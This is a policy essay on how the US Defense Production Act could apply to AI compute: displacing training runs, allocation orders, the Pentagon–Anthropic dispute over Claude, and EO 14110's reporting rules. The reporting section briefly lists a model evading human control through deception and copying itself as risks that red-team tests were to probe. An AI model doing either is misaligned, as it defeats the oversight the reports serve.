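Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 rented chips and has 90 days of training left. The Defense Department places a DO-rated order with the cloud company for 20,000 chips for 90 days. The company accepts, and no other cluster meets the specifications.

The order uses 20,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 43.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the government would pay the cloud company $108 million.

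The remaining training needs 100,000 × 90 = 9 million chip-days. If speed scales with the number of chips, the 80,000 chips left do 7.2 million chip-days of work in the first 90 days. The government then returns its 20,000 chips, and the full cluster does the last 1.8 million chip-days in another 18 days, finishing the run on day 108.

Speed may not change in proportion to the number of chips. Engineers divide a large model among groups of chips that have to work in step, and the cluster may run well only in certain sizes. They also have to stop the run, load the latest saved copy onto a new arrangement of machines and test it, then repeat this when the missing chips return. The table shows how some invented but plausible complications would affect when the run finishes.

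| Assumption | Run finishes on day |
|---|---|
| Speed scales with chips, and the chips return after day 90 | 108 |
| The government keeps the chips | 112.5 |
| The run can use chips only in blocks of 25,000, so 5,000 stand idle | 112.5 |
| Each change of size stops the run for three days | 113.4 |
| Blocks of 25,000 and two three-day stops | 117.8 |

Other problems are harder to quantify. A run on fewer chips may have to process less data at each step, and engineers may need to retune it so that the model still learns well. If the military work is secret, the cloud company might have to clear a whole building to isolate 20,000 chips. In the worst case for the developer, its lease would end on day 90 with the cluster promised to someone else, and it would have to find 1.8 million chip-days elsewhere.

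A big developer could also limit the disruption by pausing some experiments and reassigning their chips to the main training run, provided the chips were in the same building or close enough to join the run's network. For Anthropic, 20,000 H100s would have been less than 2% of the compute it was using at the end of 2025.

The Bureau's 2014 cost analysis left out the harm to displaced customers. The Bureau reasoned that replacing one order with another would probably cause a supplier "no net loss", since the supplier gets paid either way. That is true of the cloud company in the example, but the developer bears the delay.

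### The expiry date

The Defense Production Act's lapse in October and November 2025 delayed other actions under the law as well as new ratings. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, reported that the government's planned purchase of 10% of Trilogy Metals, a minerals company, had to wait until Congress renewed the law.

Congress ended the lapse in November 2025 with an extension to 30 January 2026. In December, according to the Congressional Research Service, the annual defence authorisation law moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026. A stopgap law then moved it to 11 December. According to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), President Trump signed that law on 2 September, four weeks before the deadline, so there was no second lapse.

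On 5 December 2026 the Defense Production Act was in force, with six days left. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* on 30 November that Congress had not yet passed a further spending measure. Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. A new stopgap would not extend the Act automatically, because the law sets a calendar date that Congress would have to change again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* summary differs from the law in describing the autumn extension as lasting "for the duration" of the stopgap.

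A developer that had already lost its chips would not get them back just because the Act lapsed. The Act's expiry clause preserves contracts and obligations that began before the deadline, and section 707 never expires. A cloud company that accepted the 90-day order on 10 December could therefore keep filling it into March.

The government would also have another legal basis for some new orders. DPAS rests on the Selective Service Act as well as the Defense Production Act, and the priority power in the Selective Service Act has no expiry date. That power could support a rated order for servers for the armed forces, but probably not one for rented computing time, because the Act does not mention services.

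### Limiting Title I to emergencies

According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the Defense Production Act until 30 September 2031, ending the run of short extensions. It would also let the president use Title I only to address a declared emergency or disaster.

The bill would also limit to one year any control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The president could add up to 180 days if he personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential to national defence, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The bill had no Senate counterpart in August. In June, its supporters had also filed the same language with the House Rules Committee (2026) as an addition to the annual defence authorisation bill.

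The case for the emergency requirement is that the present test is very loose. It rests on the president's judgement of what national defence needs, which he does not have to explain to the public. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* notes that the law's use has shifted over time, raising questions about its scope, oversight and effect on business. If officials had to connect each order to a declared emergency, it would be harder to use the Act as leverage in a contract dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A displaced customer would also have a specific claim to challenge in court.

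The main argument against the bill's emergency requirement is that it could disrupt ordinary defence purchases, which make up most of those 2.5 million rated orders. An agency that wants submarine parts on time does not currently need an emergency, but under the bill a supplier could argue that the parts did not "address" any emergency the president had declared. The requirement could also delay preparation. Today an agency can rate an order for computing capacity to protect the grid before an attack, but under the bill it might have to wait for a declaration.

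Presidents could avoid both problems by relying on existing emergencies. Barack Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors have kept renewing it. Trump declared another over energy on 20 January 2025, as Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) notes. A government that wanted 20,000 chips for cyber defence could probably cite the first, and one that wanted them to manage the electricity grid could try the second. The bill would give Congress and the courts a stated reason to examine, but it would probably hinder routine purchasing more than it would hinder a president determined to obtain a cluster.

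## Rationing compute and compelling companies to accept contracts

A priority rating moves a single order up a supplier's list. Officials who want a cloud company to hold chips in reserve, or to stop using them for a particular purpose, need the allocation power instead. The same provision of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4511, authorizes both powers and also lets the government make a company accept a contract it would rather refuse.

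The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* grants all of these powers in one sentence. The president may put national defence contracts ahead of others. To ensure that priority, he may require "any person he finds to be capable" of the work to accept and perform such a contract. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks national defence requires. Congress added services to the allocation clause only in 1991, and without that amendment it would be hard to ration rented processing time.

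The contract power does not cover employment contracts. A president could use it to order a company to do a job, but not to make the company's engineers stay and do the work.

### When the president has to find a shortage

Section 101(b) requires the president to make findings about scarcity and disruption. Summaries differ on when he must make them. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) treats the findings as a condition of any use of Title I.

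The text of section 101(b) is narrower, requiring the president to make the findings only to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The limit dates from the early 1950s, when Congress wanted to end most controls on civilian trade while keeping them for defence production. The next subsection, on energy supplies, supports the narrow reading because it requires findings both for controlling distribution and for requiring "priority performance of contracts or orders", a phrase with no equivalent in section 101(b). Agencies also place rated orders every day without asking the president to find that anything is scarce.

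It is less clear how section 101(b) applies to compute, because a chip is a material but processing time is a service. When Congress added services to the neighbouring subsections in 1991, it left "any material" in section 101(b) unchanged. Under a literal reading, the president could ration cloud computing across the whole civilian market without finding that it was scarce, but would need such a finding to ration chips.

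A court might resist that result, since it would give buyers of steel more protection than buyers of a service. Government lawyers would probably obtain the findings anyway. In March 2020 President Trump made such findings for "health and medical resources", and his order treated control of the civilian market as "including applicable services".

A president may also be able to avoid the requirement by taking only part of the supply. Reserving 30% of the chips at large data centres is arguably not control of "general distribution", because the market still distributes the rest, whereas dividing every chip among hospitals, banks, advertisers and AI developers plainly would be control.

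### Set-asides, directives and allotments

In 2009 Congress gave agencies 270 days to issue rules on how they would use the allocation power, but the Bureau of Industry and Security took almost five years. Its rules, in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, allow three kinds of order. The examples here are invented.

| Order | What it does | Example for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived | Every US data centre with more than 50,000 AI chips reserves 30% of them for cyber defence from 1 March to 31 May |
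| Directive | Makes a company do something or stop doing it | The same owners stop training advertising models on their newest chips and use them to look for software flaws |
| Allotment | Sets the maximum that a specific defence use may consume | The programme that protects the power grid may use up to 40 million chip-hours |

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, with 90,000 used by one training run and 10,000 spare. The 30% set-aside requires 30,000, so the run loses 20,000 of its chips, or 22%. If agencies then place rated orders for only 12,000, the other 18,000 stand idle. Over the 92 days, at $2.50 per chip-hour, the owner forgoes about $99 million in rent on the idle chips. The allocation rules do not provide for compensating the owner. A well-drafted order would reduce the waste by letting the owner rent out reserved chips to customers who agree to give them up at short notice.

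The order would also have to specify what the 30% is a share of and which chips count toward it. Thirty thousand chips scattered around the building might be useless for a large job, and an owner allowed to choose would presumably offer its oldest chips. A 30% set-aside of all the chips that the five biggest US owners held at the end of 2025 would have covered about 21% of the world's AI compute on Epoch AI's estimates, more than OpenAI was using. An order limited to large facilities in the United States would cover less.

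Commerce may use allocation only if priority ratings cannot meet defence needs, or if ratings would cause "severe and prolonged disruption" to the normal economy. It must first write a plan that includes the cause of the shortage, the share of capacity for each purpose, the start and end dates, and the effect on civilian customers. It may not ration at the retail level, and it must spread the burden fairly among suppliers. A set-aside that applied only to Microsoft would therefore be hard to defend if Amazon and Google also had suitable chips.

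Companies have less room to refuse an allocation order from Commerce than a rated order, because the allocation rules do not include the usual grounds for rejection. A company that cannot comply fully must notify Commerce immediately, explain why and do as much as it can in the meantime. Commerce can also bind a whole class of companies by publishing an order in the Federal Register, so the owner of a 60,000-chip data centre might have to reserve 18,000 chips without being notified individually.

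### Allocating nothing to a training run

If Commerce wanted to bar a cloud company from providing chips to a particular training run for 90 days, a directive would work better than an allotment. The rules describe an allotment as a ceiling on "a specific use to promote the national defense", and a commercial training run is not obviously such a use.

The government would first cite the words "to such extent", which set no minimum. Rationing always leaves some users with less than they want, and some may get nothing. The definition of a directive helps the government's case more, because it includes orders to "stop or reduce production of an item" and to prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. Commerce has therefore already interpreted "allocate" as including some prohibitions.

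The developer would reply that to allocate something is to distribute it, so moving the chips from the training run to a cyber-defence programme would count, but merely ordering them switched off would not. The rules also tie every allocation order to a supply problem, and a dangerous model is not a shortage of chips. Singling out one run would conflict with the requirement to spread the burden fairly. A judge could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

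The developer has the better argument if the government's only aim is to stop the model. Its case is much weaker if there is a real shortage, the chips go to defence work and other developers lose capacity too. The case would be hard if officials used a genuine shortage as an excuse to stop a run they already disliked. The written plan would then matter a great deal, because officials would have to explain in it why they needed that run's chips in particular.

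Commerce could try to rewrite its rules, but the statute requires it to follow the ordinary rule-making procedure, which usually involves public notice and comment. Moving the power to another department would not avoid the problem, since every agency that holds the power must issue its own rules. The rule-making provision applies to agency heads and does not mention the president, so he might try signing the order himself. A court would then be left to decide what "allocate" means.

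### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The most serious recent attempt to use Title I against an AI company concerned a model's terms of use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that both sides accept.

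Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks on a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

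Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

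On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the supply chain designation and barred defence contractors and suppliers from working with the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

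Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military, then forbade the military to use the company's products. He is not known to have issued any order under the Defense Production Act.

The Pentagon took longer than planned to stop using Claude. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended on 2 September. More than a week later, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work.

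### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) identifies them as 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, Anthropic filed a case in San Francisco challenging its designation under the first law and another in Washington challenging its designation under the second.

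In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and that the designation did not meet the terms of the statute. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum. By the time she ruled, the government had also retreated from its main technical concern, because Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also treated the threat of a DPA order as evidence against the government, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it, as Rozenshtein had pointed out in February.

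The Washington court deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic says its designation as a risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

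As the rulings stand, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors build. It may not stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the president's government-wide ban is blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned of a threat to "all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had overturned rulings for the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

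Both cases concern when the government may refuse to deal with a supplier, not whether it may force a supplier to deal with it.

### What a DPA order could have demanded

Rozenshtein published his analysis the day after Hegseth met with Amodei. It draws on James Baker, the former military appeals judge, and Charlie Bullock, who has written about how the Act applies to AI. Rozenshtein later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but his February article is not one-sided. It considers three demands the Pentagon might have made.

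Priority access to Claude as it already existed would have been the easiest to defend, since the Act is routinely used for this purpose. But the Pentagon had no trouble getting access to Claude, so priority would not have solved its problem.

The Pentagon appeared to want the same model without the two restrictions. The government could argue that removing a clause from a contract does not change the product. The facts in Judge Lin's order support this argument, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The government could also rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that language arguably favours the government, although Bullock considered neither side's case "a slam dunk".

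Anthropic could answer that its usage policy is part of the service, and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without one. Its concerns about reliability make this argument more persuasive. When a crane maker certifies a crane for ten tons, the limit is part of the product rather than an arbitrary contract term, and an order to certify the same crane for twenty would require something the maker does not offer. The comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly to the purpose.

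Anthropic could also argue that the contract power does not apply, because the president may compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority" and the company had not turned the Pentagon away in favour of other customers. The government would emphasise the words "capable of their performance", since Anthropic could clearly supply Claude.

The regulations are also more favourable to Anthropic than the statute. A company may normally reject a rated order from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale, although Commerce can direct otherwise. Commerce's rules allow allocation only when there is a shortage that ratings cannot solve or would make worse for everyone else. Hegseth had just told Anthropic that he had plenty of other vendors, which would have made it harder for the government's lawyers to argue that there was such a shortage. The same rules forbid a company to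 impose different terms because of an allocation order, which suggests that its existing terms normally continue, but they do not expressly prevent Commerce from writing new terms into the order.

The government's second demand rested on a reasonable reading of the statute but fit poorly with the government's own rules. The government might have won eventually, but probably not by the Friday deadline.

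The third demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints, would have been much harder to defend because a retrained model looks like a new product. Baker reports that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply. He disagrees, arguing that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Supreme Court's recent ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs strengthens his point, because it shows how sceptical judges can be of sweeping powers based on vague text.

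The government's best reply is that the Act defines services to include the development of a critical technology item, which officials could argue covers retraining. Because the DPA is a law about compelling companies to act, they would also have a firmer legal basis than the FBI had in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of powers they already have, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of its requests. Even under the DPA, a court might hesitate to make a company build something contrary to its own design, and Anthropic would also have had a free-speech claim.

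Legal uncertainty can help the side making the threat. Baker observes that having a power available is sometimes enough to get a result without using it. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work. The threat failed against Anthropic, but a smaller company with fewer other customers might have given in.

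Some members of Congress wanted to limit this kind of pressure. Representative Sam Liccardo planned to amend the Defense Production Act in response to the dispute, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), and Democrats in both houses prepared a measure to stop agencies from punishing AI companies over disagreements.

### Buying chips for a public cloud

If the government wants computing power rather than a particular company's model, it can buy chips. Dodge proposes using Title III of the Act to buy them for a public cloud, which the government would own and offer to agencies and eventually to outside researchers. He wants the cloud partly for security and partly to reduce the power of the few companies that own most AI infrastructure.

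Title III lets the president buy "an industrial resource or a critical technology item" for government use or resale. The president must first find that the item is essential to national defence, that industry would not otherwise supply enough of it, and that a purchase is the most practical and cost-effective remedy. Actions above $50 million need approval from Congress. Presidents can waive these conditions during a national emergency or by determining that a shortage would severely impair national defence, and they often do.

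Money is a bigger obstacle. At $30,000 per H100, Dodge's upper price, the $50 million limit would cover fewer than 1,700 chips. The DPA Fund, which pays for Title III projects, is capped at $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation. Spending all of that on H100s would buy 25,000, about 2% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and leave nothing for a building, networking or electricity. Dodge recommends raising both limits. The Pentagon has requested $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, which suggests that much larger sums are possible. A tenth of that request would buy about 100,000 H100s at the same price.

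The Reagan administration used the Act this way in the 1980s to support research into machine intelligence and microelectronics. Congress has raised the spending limit for particular goods, allowing up to $200 million for radiation-hardened electronics. Dodge suggests doing the same for AI chips. The government could build on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI tools, mostly through private clouds.

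The legal case is strongest for a cluster that protects critical infrastructure or serves the military. It is weaker for a cloud whose main purpose is to increase competition, because Title III purchases must support industrial capabilities "essential for the national defense". Chips also take time to make, so Dodge would use a priority rating to get them sooner, and acknowledges that this could displace important private users. A long-term purchase commitment might encourage manufacturers to expand, but it would not help much in an immediate crisis.

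Buying would still avoid several of the problems with compulsion. Chip makers are generally willing to sell, no customer has to leave a cluster in the middle of a training run, and the government can keep using the machines after the emergency. Buying hardware would not have given the Pentagon access to Claude, but an agency with its own cluster could run a model with published parameters without depending on its developer for continued service.

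## Compelled reports on AI training, 2023 to 2025

To prioritise or ration computing power, officials need to know who has it and how they use it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand that information. President Biden used the Act in an October 2023 executive order to require AI developers to report on their training runs. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

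### What section 705 allows

The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can make any person keep records and file reports, send inspectors to their premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether US industry can support national defence. The president doesn't have to declare an emergency or find that there is a shortage.

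Before each inquiry under this power, someone with proper authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish its answers unless the president determines that secrecy would harm national defence.

Wilfully refusing to answer carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as defying a rated order under the Act. An official who wilfully leaks confidential answers faces the same maximum. The government can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and continued refusal after the court orders compliance is contempt.

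It is unclear whether the power would remain in force if the Act lapsed on 11 December. Section 705 provides that it continues for two years after the Act expires, but a note in the U.S. Code refers to the Act's general expiry clause for the section's termination. A company that received a demand during a lapse could dispute whether the government still had the power to make it.

### Who had to report, and what

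Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still counted. These companies had to report:

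- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and any safety measures taken in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The interim wording covered tests that a company "has conducted", so a developer that had run none apparently had no test results to report.

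The second group, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, had to report its existence, location and total computing power. When a developer trained a model on rented chips, the government could therefore receive a report on the training from the developer and one on the cluster from its owner. Another part of section 4.2, on foreign customers of US cloud companies, relied on IEEPA instead.

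### The thresholds

The order told Commerce to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, and set these thresholds in the meantime:

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A cluster | A theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second |

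An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The model thresholds are set in total operations used in training, while the cluster threshold is set in operations per second. A cluster at its threshold would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model at the general threshold.

No cluster runs at its theoretical peak for long, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of peak, the run would take 10^6 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

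An Nvidia H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower but more precise, it would take about 100,000. The order didn't specify which precision to use. The table below uses the 8-bit figure.

| Run | Time at peak | Time at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100s | 11.6 days | 29 days |
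| 10^26 operations on 25,000 H100s | 23 days | 58 days |
| 10^23 operations on 50,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 operations on 1,000 H100s | 14 hours | 35 hours |

A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report, by taking longer. The biological threshold was low enough for a company with 1,000 chips to cross it in a day and a half. But a developer could use far more than 10^26 operations on experiments without reporting any of them, as long as each model stayed below the reporting threshold.

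The thresholds were meant to cover very few companies. When Commerce proposed permanent rules in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them (Federal Register, 2024). The same thresholds would cover more activity now. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equalled roughly 35 clusters at the threshold. If all of it could have worked on one model at 40% of peak speed, it would have passed 10^26 operations in about 20 hours. However, the order required Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date.

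### What the companies handed over

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said it would require companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data.

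The companies' test results were hard to compare. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. One developer might report that its model had failed to help with a biological weapon after a week of expert testing, and another might report the same result after an afternoon.

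By October 2024, companies had told the government about their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes the respondents as major AI developers and compute providers. The department's announcement named no companies and gave no results, so outsiders can't judge how useful the answers were. It also doesn't mention any action officials took in response.

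### The proposed quarterly reports

On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule that would have turned the survey into a standing obligation. It covered US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, as well as anyone located in the United States. The process would have worked as follows:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned in the next six months.
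2. BIS would send questions covering the subjects in Biden's order and any other safety or national security concerns.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

Under the rule's simpler test for models, any training run above 10^26 operations would trigger a report, whether or not the model looked dangerous. "Training" included later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. For clusters, BIS raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

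BIS estimated that the new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or some eight weeks of one person's time.

Under the quarterly schedule, a training run could start and finish before the developer had to report it. Suppose a developer filed its notice on 15 April, decided a week later to train a new model, and ran the 29-day job from 1 May to 30 May. Its next notice would be due on 15 July. If BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers would be due on 14 August, 76 days after the run ended. A developer that planned its runs further ahead would give the government more warning.

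The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, called the rule a good first step but thought a quarterly snapshot had limited value without more context. It also wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour by their systems within a week of discovering it. Such reports would suit a safety regulator better than a quarterly survey, but requiring them would make the rule harder to describe as a study of industrial capacity.

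BIS took comments until 11 October. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the quarterly reports never began.

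### Was it a proper use of a production law?

Critics in Congress thought Biden was using a law about production to regulate an industry. At a U.S. House hearing on the order, the opening speaker asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" In a July 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz complained of "novel requirements that Congress never expressly enacted into law".

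Representative Jay Obernolte challenged Raimondo on this in June 2024, arguing that the Act was for securing munitions in wartime and that the AI companies had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that modern defence depended on AI, chips and data centres as well as tanks and missiles. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sided with Obernolte in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), arguing that the Act exists to remedy shortages of critical goods and that AI was not in short supply.

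The shortage argument is weak against section 705. A shortage matters for some uses of the allocation and purchasing powers, but the 2003 sentence lets the government study what industry can do, and officials may need such a study to find out whether there is a shortage. Obernolte's point about the supply chain is also less convincing after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude.

Writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, Mehra (2025) makes a more careful case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but stresses that the information must serve "the enforcement or administration" of the Act, whose purpose is to secure goods and services for national defence. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear link between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind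 it. Mehra finds no such link in an order concerned with bias, job losses and the labelling of AI-generated content, and suspects that the government wanted the information mainly to prepare future regulation.

But those concerns come from the opening sections of a long order covering many agencies. A court would probably start with Section 4.2, which gives a different reason for the reports: to ensure that "safe, reliable, and effective AI" remains available, including for national defence and critical infrastructure.

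BIS explained in the Federal Register that the government needed to know how many US companies could supply advanced models, because makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. It said the government needed the safety results because an unreliable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident, and the security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on. BIS also wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used such models.

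Defenders could also point out that BIS has long conducted regular surveys of industries for the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, asking about employment, finances, supply chains and research. BIS planned to run the AI reports through this programme. Alan Estevez, the head of the bureau, said in a BIS press release (2024) that the rule would build on its "long history" of such surveys. Commerce had also sent a questionnaire to chip companies during the 2021 shortage.

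The AI survey did differ from a typical industry survey, since it asked about things like whether a model can copy itself rather than how many bearings a factory can make. White House adviser Ben Buchanan also gave critics some useful evidence when he told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", which sounds like product regulation. But neither the order's reporting provisions nor the proposed rule required a company to pass a test or wait for permission before releasing a model.

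Mehra also suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine because compliance could be expensive and delay product launches, but does not estimate the cost. Even at $500 an hour, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year would come to $2.5 million, which is hardly of vast economic significance. An argument from political significance would be stronger, since Congress and many states were already debating how to regulate AI.

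The January 2024 survey was probably lawful. It resembled earlier BIS surveys, and the government had a plausible defence reason to ask about each main subject. The quarterly rule was somewhat more open to legal challenge because it had no end date and let BIS ask about almost any safety concern, although section 705 expressly allows the government to "require such reports". No court ruled on either before Trump revoked the order.

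A demand for a model itself would be harder to defend. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether the Trump administration could force developers to submit models for government testing. They concluded that this "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities" and that Title VII's information power was meant for a marginal role, such as finding weak points in supply chains. Section 705 allows the government to inspect "property" as well as records, and the government could argue that a model is property, but inspecting a company's property is different from spending weeks trying to make it design a cyberattack.

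### Since the revocation

Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 in place, and Commerce still holds the power to use it under the 2012 executive order on the DPA. A president could order a new survey without going to Congress, as long as the Act remained in force. Mehra thinks that even a reporting order could be lawful if it focused on specific foreign threats, and suggests that courts would defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities because of such threats.

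The rule against demanding information that the government already has could be an obstacle. Some developers now submit models for voluntary review before release, and a developer that had done so could argue that the government already had its test results. It would have more trouble arguing this about its clusters or future training plans.

By early December 2026, no federal requirement to report training runs had replaced the 2024 survey. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

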